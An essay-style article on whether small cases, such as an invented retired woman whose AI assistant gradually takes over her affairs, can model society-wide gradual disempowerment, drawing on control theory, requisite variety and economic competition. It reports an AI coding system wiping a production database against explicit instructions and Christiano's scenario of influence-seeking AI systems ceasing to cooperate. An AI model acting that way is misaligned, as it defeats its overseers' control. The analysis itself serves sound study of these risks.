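# Gradual loss of human control to AI: whether small cases can stand for large ones

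## What it means to lose control in small steps

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, loss of control usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop their AI systems. Some researchers use the phrase more widely, for a condition in which people can no longer steer their own lives and institutions, whether or not a machine has taken charge. Most of the literature concerns a sudden loss, in which a capable system with the wrong goals takes power. A smaller part concerns a gradual loss, in which people hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until they have little of consequence left to decide. No society has gone through this from beginning to end, so it is hard to study directly. Researchers can study small cases, such as a single person whose options shrink as a system takes over her affairs. Whether these cases show what would happen to a society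 depends on what control is and on what one case needs in order to stand for another.

### Control, delegation and disempowerment

Definitions of loss of control are easier to find than definitions of control itself, and they differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, applied both definitions to a recent accident in which a coding system wiped an entire production database although its instructions forbade any change. The accident counted as a loss of control under the European definition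 but not under the report's, because people regained control without difficulty.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Nobody has this kind of control over winning the lottery without cheating, because nobody can do it reliably, or over making the sun rise, because it rises whatever anyone does. The definition does not mention power over other things, and the paper gives the example of a farmer who cannot cook and goes hungry after a great harvest. Losing control of an AI system is therefore a separate event from losing control of what people care about, such as the food supply. For example, courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence lose some control over their work even though no AI system has gained any.

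Control in this sense comes in degrees, and a complete claim about it includes who has control and at what level. A delivery company's driver may fail to keep the day's schedule while the company as a whole still delivers its parcels on time.

Delegation means handing a task or a decision to another person or to a machine. It doesn't necessarily reduce control. For example, a company that delegates its driving achieves more than it could if its directors did the driving themselves. Delegation starts to become a loss of control when whoever delegated the task can no longer tell how it is going, change its aim or take it back.

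*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger term, "disempowerment", for the condition of people who cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. It distinguishes a relative form, in which people stay wealthy while their share of influence over the economy shrinks, from an absolute form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by the usual statistics. The relative form is hard to notice early because people can become more comfortable while they lose control.

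### Gradual and sudden loss, and how to grade them

In the sudden scenario, a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those of its makers, acts abruptly to secure a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, requires no coordinated seizure of power. Human influence over the economy, culture and the state declines as AI improves by increments, because institutions come to need people less. Unlike a sudden loss, a gradual one might have no clear date or culprit. This worries Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He says each decision to delegate may make perfect sense, yet millions of them can add up to a situation where no human is really deciding anything.

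The speed of a loss of control does not determine how bad it is. Stix and colleagues grade losses by severity, meaning how many people are affected and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm means stopping both the system's further actions and the damage it has already set going. They compare this to halting a row of dominoes mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. A loss can therefore score low on persistence and still leave lasting damage.

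These two scales give three classes of loss of control. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is hard and costly but possible. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. The boundary of the Deviation class is about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment.

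The scheme fits gradual loss less well than its two scales suggest. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an economic estimate. They then used the same estimate for both scales, which puts every scenario on a diagonal, with costly events counted as persistent and cheap ones as fleeting. By their logarithmic formula, an event that cost one person $100,000 would score about 34 out of 100 on both severity and persistence, even if she could never escape it. They also left out human disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. A small case of gradual loss is likely to combine low severity with high persistence, which their graph can't show, but the two scales can still describe it without the dollar figures.

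### An invented example: the household assistant

The following case is invented. A retired woman lives alone and has an AI assistant that can act in her name.

She first hands over her bills, because she paid the electricity company late twice in one winter and owed a fee, and the assistant does not miss dates. By Chin and colleagues' definition, her control has, if anything, grown, because the goal is still hers and she now reaches it every month. But she gives up the half-hour at the kitchen table when she used to see where her money went, and when she once noticed that an insurer had raised its price.

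Next, she lets the assistant book her appointments, because it can do so online in seconds and she waits forty minutes when she phones the clinic. She loses the chance to negotiate which doctor she sees and on which day, and after a year she no longer knows how the booking system works.

Many of her messages concern bills and appointments, so it makes sense to let the assistant answer those too. At first it drafts replies to the pharmacy and she approves them. The drafts are good, so she stops reading them, and soon the assistant is also answering her niece's questions about Sunday lunch. Other people lose their direct knowledge of her, though she may not miss it. Her niece would have heard on the telephone if something was wrong, but now she gets a cheerful and accurate reply.

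Then the assistant starts to shortlist her choices. Hardly anyone would read all forty home-insurance policies on the market, so the assistant shows her three. Later it does the same for plumbers, day trips and doctors. She still makes every choice herself, but her option set, the outcomes she can actually bring about, has shrunk to what the assistant shows her. Boudreaux calls this agenda control, which means shaping which options reach the people who decide. He considers it the subtlest way for AI to erode human agency, because people do not know about the options they never see.

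In the end she cannot easily get rid of the assistant. It holds her passwords and payment orders, her friends write to an address that it answers, and she has forgotten which company supplies her gas. Keeping it for another month is still the sensible choice, because giving it up would take weeks of work and a month of keeping it brings only minor annoyances. Even if she wanted to replace it, she would probably rely on it to suggest alternatives. The earlier steps were safe because she could undo them, and she has now lost that ability.

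The case deliberately leaves open whether the manufacturer earns a commission on the three policies and whether the assistant has a goal that her dismissing it would frustrate. Severity is low throughout, because one person is affected and she is warm, fed and solvent. Persistence starts near zero with the bills and is considerable by the end.

### What it takes for one case to model another

Philosophers of science call the part of the world that a model represents its target. Here the target is a large-scale outcome, either a society that has lost control or one in which power is concentrated in a few hands. The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the relations between a model and its target into three kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains using a model of gas molecules as billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the features they share, such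 as mass. The negative analogy consists of the features on which they differ, such as colour, which balls have and molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of whatever nobody has settled yet, such as whether molecules that collide by Newton's laws tend towards equilibrium. Most research concerns the neutral analogy, because it supplies the questions worth testing.

One similarity between the household assistant and the larger case is delegation. Households, firms and ministries all hand tasks to AI systems for reasons that each make sense on their own. The cases also differ substantially. The woman has a niece, a bank and a court system outside the arrangement, any of which might step in, while humanity as a whole has no such outsiders. But a society has millions of members who can compare experiences, organise and vote. Open questions include whether the narrowing needs someone who wants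 it, and whether a million such households would amount to a society without control.

A model can turn out to be wrong about an unsettled feature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron. A model of one person could fail in a similar way when researchers extend it to many people.

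Counting similarities does not help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Sameness of colour among swans has the same logical form as congruence among line segments, but if swans of the same colour flock together, that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to occur in groups. Hesse therefore required that the feature we want to carry over be causally connected, in the small case, to the features both cases share. She also required that the large case not be known to lack anything essential to the small one. The woman's case may be quite relevant to a parliament if she is stuck because skills lapse wherever a machine takes over the work, but it has little relevance if she is stuck because she lives alone.

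The encyclopedia's entry finds the causal requirement somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and inferred that pointed rods would attract lightning too. He relied on a long and striking correlation, without an established cause to connect the properties. He also asked for the experiment to be done, and people who study whole societies will find that the hardest part of his example to follow.

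### Four uses of a small case

People may cite a small case to prove that something can happen, to model a mechanism, to test a measure, or merely to illustrate a point. Much confusion comes from treating evidence that is sufficient for one of these uses as if it were sufficient for another.

One real, well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, as long as it contains the thing in question. The wiped database proves that a system in ordinary use can act against explicit instructions. A documented case like the invented household would prove that a person can lose control in this way, but it would not show how often people do or whether a country could.

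A model of a mechanism needs much more evidence. Researchers have to show that removing the supposed cause stops the narrowing in the small case, for example by giving some users the full list of policies and others only the shortlist. They also need evidence that the same cause operates in the target and that nothing there cancels it. Charles Darwin's argument from the breeding of domestic animals to natural selection is a famous success of this type, even though breeders select on purpose and nature does not. Yet Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy, together with what he knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". He planned to test the hypothesis by seeing whether it explained a large number of facts, and the case for it rested on those facts.

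Engineers learn about a full-sized aeroplane by testing a scale model in a wind tunnel, even though the two are made of different materials. Researchers can use small cases in a similar way to test a measure of control. They need cases where they know independently whether someone's options have narrowed, so they can check that the measure changes when, and only when, the options do. Counting the choices the retired woman makes in a week would not detect that the shortlists had narrowed her options, because she chooses as often as before. Even if a measure passed this test, researchers would need separate evidence that its numbers mean the same thing for a population.

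The household assistant example is only an illustration, so it needs to be clear and honestly labeled, but it doesn't need evidence. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* calls this the didactic function of an analogy. It distinguishes this from the heuristic function, which is to suggest that a property might exist, and the argumentative function, which is to support the belief that it does. Readers can easily start treating a vivid illustration as an argument, but finding the retired woman's troubles believable doesn't tell them how common such troubles are.

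Some researchers hold that people lose control in the same way at every scale. Others hold that competition and the replacement of human work drive the large-scale loss. Sceptics hold that a gradual loss of control is unproven or unlikely. They disagree about whether anyone can measure how people's options narrow, whether people who use AI are losing control over their own decisions, and whether options can narrow without a controller who wants them to. They also disagree about whether personal losses add up to a collective one, and whether anyone could reverse these losses.

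## The view that control is lost in the same way at every scale

Chin and colleagues give the most developed argument for treating small and large losses of control as one phenomenon. Their definition of control mentions goals and success but not size, so it applies to anything that can set a goal. They call such a thing an entity, and whatever it uses to reach its goals a system. A retired woman, a firm and a ministry are all entities. So is a looser body like Nicolas Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians formed in France in the mid-1930s who published under that one name and aimed to put modern mathematics on a rigorous footing. Entities can contain smaller entities, and they can be part of their own systems. The United States, for example, set the goal of putting a man on the Moon and used up to 400,000 workers to reach it.

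On this account, an entity must meet four conditions to be in control. It must be able to set and change its goals. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with disturbances. If parts of the system have their own goals, those must fit the goals of the whole. These conditions draw heavily on cybernetics, the study of regulation and communication in machines and living things, which looks for what all regulators have in common. If Chin and colleagues are right, a woman or a government loses control because one or more of these same conditions has failed.

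### The four conditions in one household

Goals come in levels. The woman with the household assistant renews a policy each March to keep her house insured, and she insures it so that she can keep it. An entity must be able to reset its lower goals when circumstances change, or they can ruin the higher ones. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who finds the road to the airport closed, refuses to change route and loses the whole holiday. Suppose the woman told her assistant to find the cheapest policy, and later inherited her sister's jewellery. The assistant still buys the cheapest cover every March. She could change the instruction in one sentence, but she no longer sees anything that would remind her to.

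The control loop can break at any of its three steps, sensing, deciding or intervening. A truck driver may have forgotten his glasses, be drunk or have bad brakes, and any of these can cause the same crash. In the household, the woman stopped sensing when she gave up her half-hour with the bills. She handed over much of the deciding when she began choosing from shortlists, and she can't easily intervene because the assistant holds her passwords.

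Her loss of sensing is partly a result of the assistant working well. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the source of much of this vocabulary, describes a good regulator as a barrier to information. If someone in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can tell how hot it is outside, the air conditioner is failing. Similarly, an assistant that settles every dispute with the electricity company keeps the woman from learning that there was a dispute. The better it works, the less she knows about what it protects her from, and the harder it would be for her to take over.

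She can still check whether the lights are on, but this is a poor substitute. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on language models that act as judges, restates Ashby's result that a regulator can at best regulate partly if it senses only outcomes and not the disturbances that cause them.

Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. They describe a driver who earns a bonus for scanning each parcel at the right address, and who scans the parcels there and then keeps them. The household would have a similar problem if the manufacturer earned a commission on the three policies. But misalignment doesn't require a rival interest. The assistant might close the woman's taxi account to save money, as she asked, and so strand her on the day of an appointment it booked at a distant clinic. She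 could prevent most trouble of this kind by approving every step herself, but then the assistant could do much less for her. Chin and colleagues see this trade-off as common, since rules that keep a part aligned usually also limit what it can do.

### Requisite variety

A mathematical result supports the capacity condition. Ashby presents the result as a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator). D picks a row of a table, R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. R's goal is to get the same outcome every time, such as a room at 20 degrees.

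Suppose that no outcome appears twice in any column, so that one response to two different disturbances never gives the same result. With nine rows and a single column, R can only watch nine different outcomes occur. With three columns, R can at best hold the outcome steady for three rows by changing column each time. At the fourth row it has to reuse a column, and a new outcome gets in. In general, a table with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c different outcomes. If we measure variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the division becomes a subtraction:

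V(outcomes) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

With nine disturbances and three responses, the minimum variety of outcomes is about 3.17 − 1.58 = 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. R needs nine responses to reduce this to one outcome. Under the law of requisite variety, only a greater variety of responses can lower the minimum variety of outcomes for a given set of disturbances.

The lower bound depends heavily on the assumption about repeated outcomes. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can serve gin to Mrs B and sherry to either man, so two drinks are enough for three guests. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the lower bound drops by log k.

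Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects a popular version of the law, which says that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and escapes poisons in a complex environment.

Going from forty policies to three has shrunk the woman's option set, but whether she has lost control over keeping her house insured depends on whether the three cover what is likely to happen to it. If the other thirty-seven offer the same cover from different insurers, she has lost very little. If her house stands on clay and none of the three covers subsidence, she has lost control of that goal, and she may not find out until the house is damaged.

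Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (its effective variety), and they hold that control depends on the latter. For example, a heating system that its owner has set never to run at full power may fail in a blizzard it could have handled. The woman could still telephone an insurer that isn't on her list, but she has stopped doing so, and after enough years she won't know how.

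They report that the payments company Klarna went through something similar. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff had reportedly averaged eleven. Klarna let its workforce shrink. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started hiring again. Most customers had ordinary problems, so the averages looked good while Klarna was losing its ability to deal with unusual ones.

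### One condition at three scales

Chin and colleagues apply each condition to individuals, to coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and to humanity as a whole, and they give at least one case for each of the twelve pairings. Their cases of individuals who lost the ability to set goals are suicides to which chatbots allegedly contributed. Their evidence that individuals lose capacity comes mainly from trials in which people did worse at a task after researchers withdrew AI help. For humanity's loss of capacity, they cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025. They fear that many separate decision-makers, who used to make unrelated mistakes, will come to share the mistakes of a few models.

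Goal alignment is a useful condition to compare across the three scales because only the entity changes. The individual case is a 19-year-old man who went to the British Queen's residence with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill her, after an AI companion called Sarai had encouraged him. Chin and colleagues argue that such systems can pick up a person's existing leanings and strengthen them. The person then experiences the change as a sincere preference of his own, and keeps pursuing goals that have moved away from the values they were supposed to serve. This may well have happened here, but Chin and colleagues don't establish what the man valued before he met Sarai, so it is hard to tell whether his goals drifted or the chatbot merely encouraged a goal he already had.

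The group case is a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler, which Starbucks in South Korea launched in May 2026 on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many Koreans took its slogan, about thwacking the tumbler on the table, as mockery of the country's pro-democracy movement. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost his job. Chin and colleagues report that, by the company's account, someone had allegedly asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. The tool produced one without accounting for the date, which any Korean employee might have been expected to notice. The company also had a four-stage approval process involving seven people, but some of them reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The AI tool was misaligned with the company's wider goals, but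 the company's sensing had also failed.

Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity differs from a coordinated group in kind as well as in size. It has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. It can still sometimes behave like a single entity, as when people detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Mostly, though, humanity's goals emerge from billions of people who argue, trade and imitate each other. Misalignment at this scale means that these goals drift away from the ones people would choose. Chin and colleagues suspect that the recommender systems that select which ideas reach people contribute to this drift.

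Chin and colleagues' main evidence is a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative and led them to follow right-wing accounts. The shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. Chin and colleagues argue that even a modest bias like this, compounded over months and across a population, is enough to change what people collectively want. The experiment measured individuals on one platform, so the case for humanity as a whole rests on those individual results and an assumption about how they combine.

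### Losing control when nobody gains it

Requisite variety explains how people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, as in the courts flooded with fake evidence. Chin and colleagues point out that AI can increase the disturbances people face while their capacity to respond stays the same. A fault at one of the large model suppliers could also halt work at thousands of companies at once without giving anyone more control.

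If this is correct, a small case can be relevant to a society even without a scheming assistant. An example would be a household that simply becomes too complicated for its owner.

They also claim that people already lose control through systems far below superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly everything). One of their examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud. The claim is true, but it is easy to satisfy because they define loss of control broadly enough to include missed trains, damaged goods and lost elections, which they observe happen all the time. Under this definition, the existence of small losses is little evidence of how likely a grave one is.

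Chin and colleagues agree that the important distinction is between failures an entity can recover from and failures that keep growing. They compare this to stability in engineering, where some systems settle back after a shock and others move further away. Knowing which condition failed isn't enough to tell whether the entity will recover or the failure will keep growing. Klarna could recover because its managers could see that service had got worse and there were people outside the company to hire, whereas humanity would have no one outside it to hire.

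### Whether the same conditions mean the same causes

*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's book of that name, recommends a cybernetic framing because loss of control is otherwise hard to analyse or even discuss. The four conditions are useful as a shared vocabulary because they let people ask the same questions about a household and a country, but the answers may involve quite different causes. In the three cases of misaligned goals, a companion chatbot encouraged one man's plan, a company's staff approved material they hadn't read, and a ranking system changed which posts people saw. The remedies also differ, since Starbucks can require its managers to open their attachments, but that would not have helped the man with the crossbow.

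The law of requisite variety holds at every scale because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table, regardless of what produces the outcomes. Ashby therefore wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment". Its use here is limited because anyone who applies it to a society has to fill in the table, by listing what might go wrong, what people could do about it and what would follow in each case. This is extremely hard to do for a country, though feasible for a thermostat.

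Some writers who use Ashby's law of requisite variety acknowledge the limits of applying it in this way. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that a single audit cannot oversee AI agents that continually produce new behaviour, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, suggests that applying the law to institutions and nations is more art than science.

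Chin and colleagues could reply that a failed condition is itself a causal explanation. If a boiler is too weak for a blizzard, its weakness explains why the room is cold. A stronger boiler would have kept the room warm, whether the builder had skimped or the factory had made a mistake. Similarly, a parliament will struggle to direct its ministries' AI systems if it cannot find out what they are doing, whatever the reason. The reasons differ from case to case, but they only explain how the condition came to fail.

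I think this reply is partly successful.

The analogy satisfies Mary Hesse's requirement that the features two cases share be causally connected to the feature we want to carry over. A small case can then support the claim that if a society's sensing fails as the woman's did, the society will lose control of the goals that depended on that sensing. But the case gives little reason to expect that the society's sensing will fail. The woman stopped looking at her bills because the assistant was reliable and nobody else had a reason to look. Auditors, journalists and opposition politicians watch a finance ministry, and some of them want to find mistakes.

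The reply also works only where someone can identify the failed condition without looking at the outcome. An engineer can read a boiler's power off its label before winter. Alignment is harder to check in advance because Chin and colleagues define it by its effects. Someone who learns only that the goals were misaligned learns little more than that one got in the way of the other.

The problem is worse when the entity is humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues infer the goals of large, loosely organised entities from their behaviour, and acknowledge that this is rather subjective. If humanity's goals are whatever its behaviour suggests, almost any outcome can be interpreted as one it wanted, and it is unclear what would count as failure.

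The conditions also overlap. Chin and colleagues discuss the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. They read the accident as a lack of capacity, because the seal couldn't withstand the cold that morning, and also as misalignment, because the goal of launching often conflicted with the goal of launching safely. If the same accident fits several conditions, almost any accident will probably fit at least one, so a good fit is weak evidence that small and large losses work alike. Looking at an accident in both ways may still help prevent the next one.

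The cases at the three scales also do not test the framework. Chin and colleagues call them illustrative and selected them to show each condition failing. To test the framework, researchers would rate the four conditions in a number of households and organisations beforehand, then see whether those with failed conditions lost control more often than the others. They would also look for households and organisations that lost control even though all four conditions seemed to hold.

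Such cases are most likely where several capable entities react to one another. For example, two rival firms may each have a sound control loop and still keep upsetting each other's plans. Chin and colleagues recognise that an entity's environment contains other entities that respond to it, but leave these interactions to further work. The woman can mostly ignore such interactions when she deals with her assistant, but firms and governments have to deal with their rivals every day.

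## The view that competition and replacement drive the large-scale loss

Rivalry of this kind is central to the best-known argument about gradual loss. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people to run. In their account, AI will remove that need, and institutions that keep relying on people will lose out to competitors. Institutions will then drift away from what people want, even if every AI system does what its operator asks. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the argument as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Position papers defend a claim and don't have to report experiments. This one bases its forecast on economics, history and theories of cultural evolution.

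### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it satisfies people's preferences. Some of this alignment comes from explicit control, meaning actions people take to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or boycotting. The rest comes from implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and consent. For example, a mining company may pay for a clinic in a remote town because it needs healthy miners, even if nobody voted for the clinic and the managers don't care about the miners.

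Implicit alignment also gives explicit control much of its force, since a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more than explicit control. They think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

People who hold this view accept that states have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocides. But they argue that even those states depended on people, who kept some influence over them, and that systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A state or an economy that ran on AI would not have this limit. It might also follow bad incentives more effectively. If a company already profits from addictive products, better tools will help it make them more addictive.

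### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because she earned the money through useful work, and because many strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and they lose their main way of influencing what the economy produces.

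Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly do both. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If the model is right, rising wages would not show that workers are safe.

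On this view, firms with strict human oversight are likely to lose ground to firms that let AI systems decide on investments and supplies. AI systems can be copied for the price of computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, and few equivalent costs apply to AI. Firms and students may stop investing in the skills for a job before a machine can do it, because they expect that one will. The resulting shortage of skilled people then makes the machine more necessary.

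Consumer choice, boycotts and strikes give people explicit control over the economy, and these weaken. The implicit alignment that came from needing workers, whose wages gave consumers money to spend, disappears. In the relative form of disempowerment, people may live comfortably on dividends or a basic income while more and more economic activity serves AI operations, such as building computing infrastructure. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities might become unaffordable even if entertainment is very cheap.

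Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning shares won't protect people. The argument is based on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. Useful variants, such as recipes and ways to settle disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones spread too, but a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. This dependence on human hosts implicitly aligns culture with human interests. People also control culture explicitly through education, criticism, content moderation and efforts to promote certain values.

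AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, and they may come to make up much of the audience too. Ideas could then spread because machines reproduce them easily, whether or not the ideas help anyone. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the persona entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can bring it out even in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading because they found it interesting. The example shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but not that the pattern could survive without people.

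The comparison for relative disempowerment in culture is with Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Human culture as a whole could similarly flourish beside a much larger machine culture. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer understand the culture around them, or they become a resource in ideological battles between AI systems.

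The argument is harder to assess for culture than for the economy. Culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so people might come to approve of whatever culture the machines produce.

### The state

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. They add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, and that this helped bring about democracy two generations later. Their main example of the reverse is the rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and so has less need to listen to its citizens. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages might resemble a rentier state.

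Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that harms the population they come from risks a coup or an uprising. Even a totalitarian government needs people in its security forces. Automated forces would remove this check, and better surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grow. Judges and officials also use discretion when they apply the law, and AI systems could take over much of this work. States have a strong incentive to allow these changes, because a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that doesn't.

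Citizens explicitly control the state through voting, public consultation and protest. Under relative disempowerment, elections continue and public services may improve, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Under absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat, and citizens cannot understand the laws without AI.

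*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside government. Institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time, they become less able to exercise judgment, until people can no longer contest the machines' decisions and the votes and formal authority they still hold have little effect.

### How loss in one domain speeds the others

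One objection is that the three domains check each other, since states regulate markets and public opinion can bring down governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these connections can also do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and looser rules would then make them richer.

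Using one domain to fix another may also move the problem instead of solving it. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes its profits to support everyone. Citizens would have an income, but they would depend on the state they used to fund, which would give the government economic leverage over them. Giving the state power over harmful AI-made culture would likewise let it shape what citizens think of the state.

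The domains also face similar pressures, so they may all weaken at once, leaving none strong enough to help the others recover. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the loss but say much less about feedback that might slow it. Jedlička (2026) criticises this omission in *Why do we need social singularity?*

### Earlier and related accounts

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an influential forerunner of this view. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worried that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals we can measure, while the goals we care about are often hard to measure. Trial and error can show how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her election would help create the society Bob wants. Police could similarly reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would correct the worst of these failures until the corrections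 became too complicated for humans to reason about.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He also expected states that held back to fall behind their competitors economically and militarily. The second half of his post describes a more sudden ending, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating once people can no longer recover. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on AI systems seeking influence.

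Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes another gradual route to catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations make each other worse. Society may recover from individual shocks while becoming more fragile overall. Replacement of workers is only one of the harms, and the story ends in visible collapse, whereas the economy in Kulveit and colleagues' relative scenario could keep growing.

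Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, concentrate on dependence. Once AI-run operations set the pace of business, a firm needs more AI just to keep up. Systems that began by writing emails go on to supervise departments and manage supply chains that no person could follow. In their terms, this self-reinforcing dependence leads to irreversible entanglement, in which people have lost the skills to take over and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods, as switching off the power grid would. Armies face the same problem, because a force without AI would be outmatched.

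The woman with the household assistant had a similar problem with her passwords and her forgotten gas supplier, but she became dependent because each step saved her time. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, a firm's managers may see the danger clearly and still go ahead because their competitors have.

### Two insurers and their reviewers

If competition between institutions causes the large-scale loss, a case with one person and one system leaves out the main mechanism. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as involving many agents. The loss in the household assistant case may be unintentional, but it doesn't involve many agents. The woman has no competitors who would gain an advantage or replace her if she kept paying her own bills.

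A more suitable small case would have at least two institutions. In an invented example, two insurers, North and South, share a market equally, and the woman could buy her home insurance from either. Both use AI to decide claims and employ people to check each decision before it goes out. Each firm makes a profit of $10 million a year.

The reviewers cost each firm $2 million a year and prevent mistakes that would cost it $3 million, so they are worth $1 million. But checking takes two weeks, and a firm without reviewers could settle claims in a day. If only one firm drops its reviewers, its faster service wins over customers worth $4 million in yearly profit from its rival. If both drop them, neither gains customers. The yearly profits, in millions of dollars with North's first, are:

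| | South keeps reviewers | South drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps reviewers** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **North drops reviewers** | 13, 6 | 9, 9 |

North earns $3 million more by dropping its reviewers, whatever South does. The same is true of South, so both drop them, and each ends up $1 million worse off than if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An insurer with no rival would keep its reviewers, because dropping them would cost it $1 million and win it no customers. In general, if the reviewers are worth n to a firm and faster service would win it customers worth g, the firm gains by dropping them whenever g is greater than n.

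Suppose the AI wrongly refuses the woman's claim for a cracked wall. Nobody at her insurer is responsible for catching the mistake, and she can't switch to a firm with reviewers because there isn't one. Neither firm wanted this outcome. A researcher who studied only the woman and her insurer might blame greedy managers or bad software and recommend replacing one or the other. But new managers competing with the same rival would have the same incentives.

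Dependence can then grow as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The reviewers find other jobs, nobody trains others to do the work, and after ten years neither firm could easily bring reviewers back.

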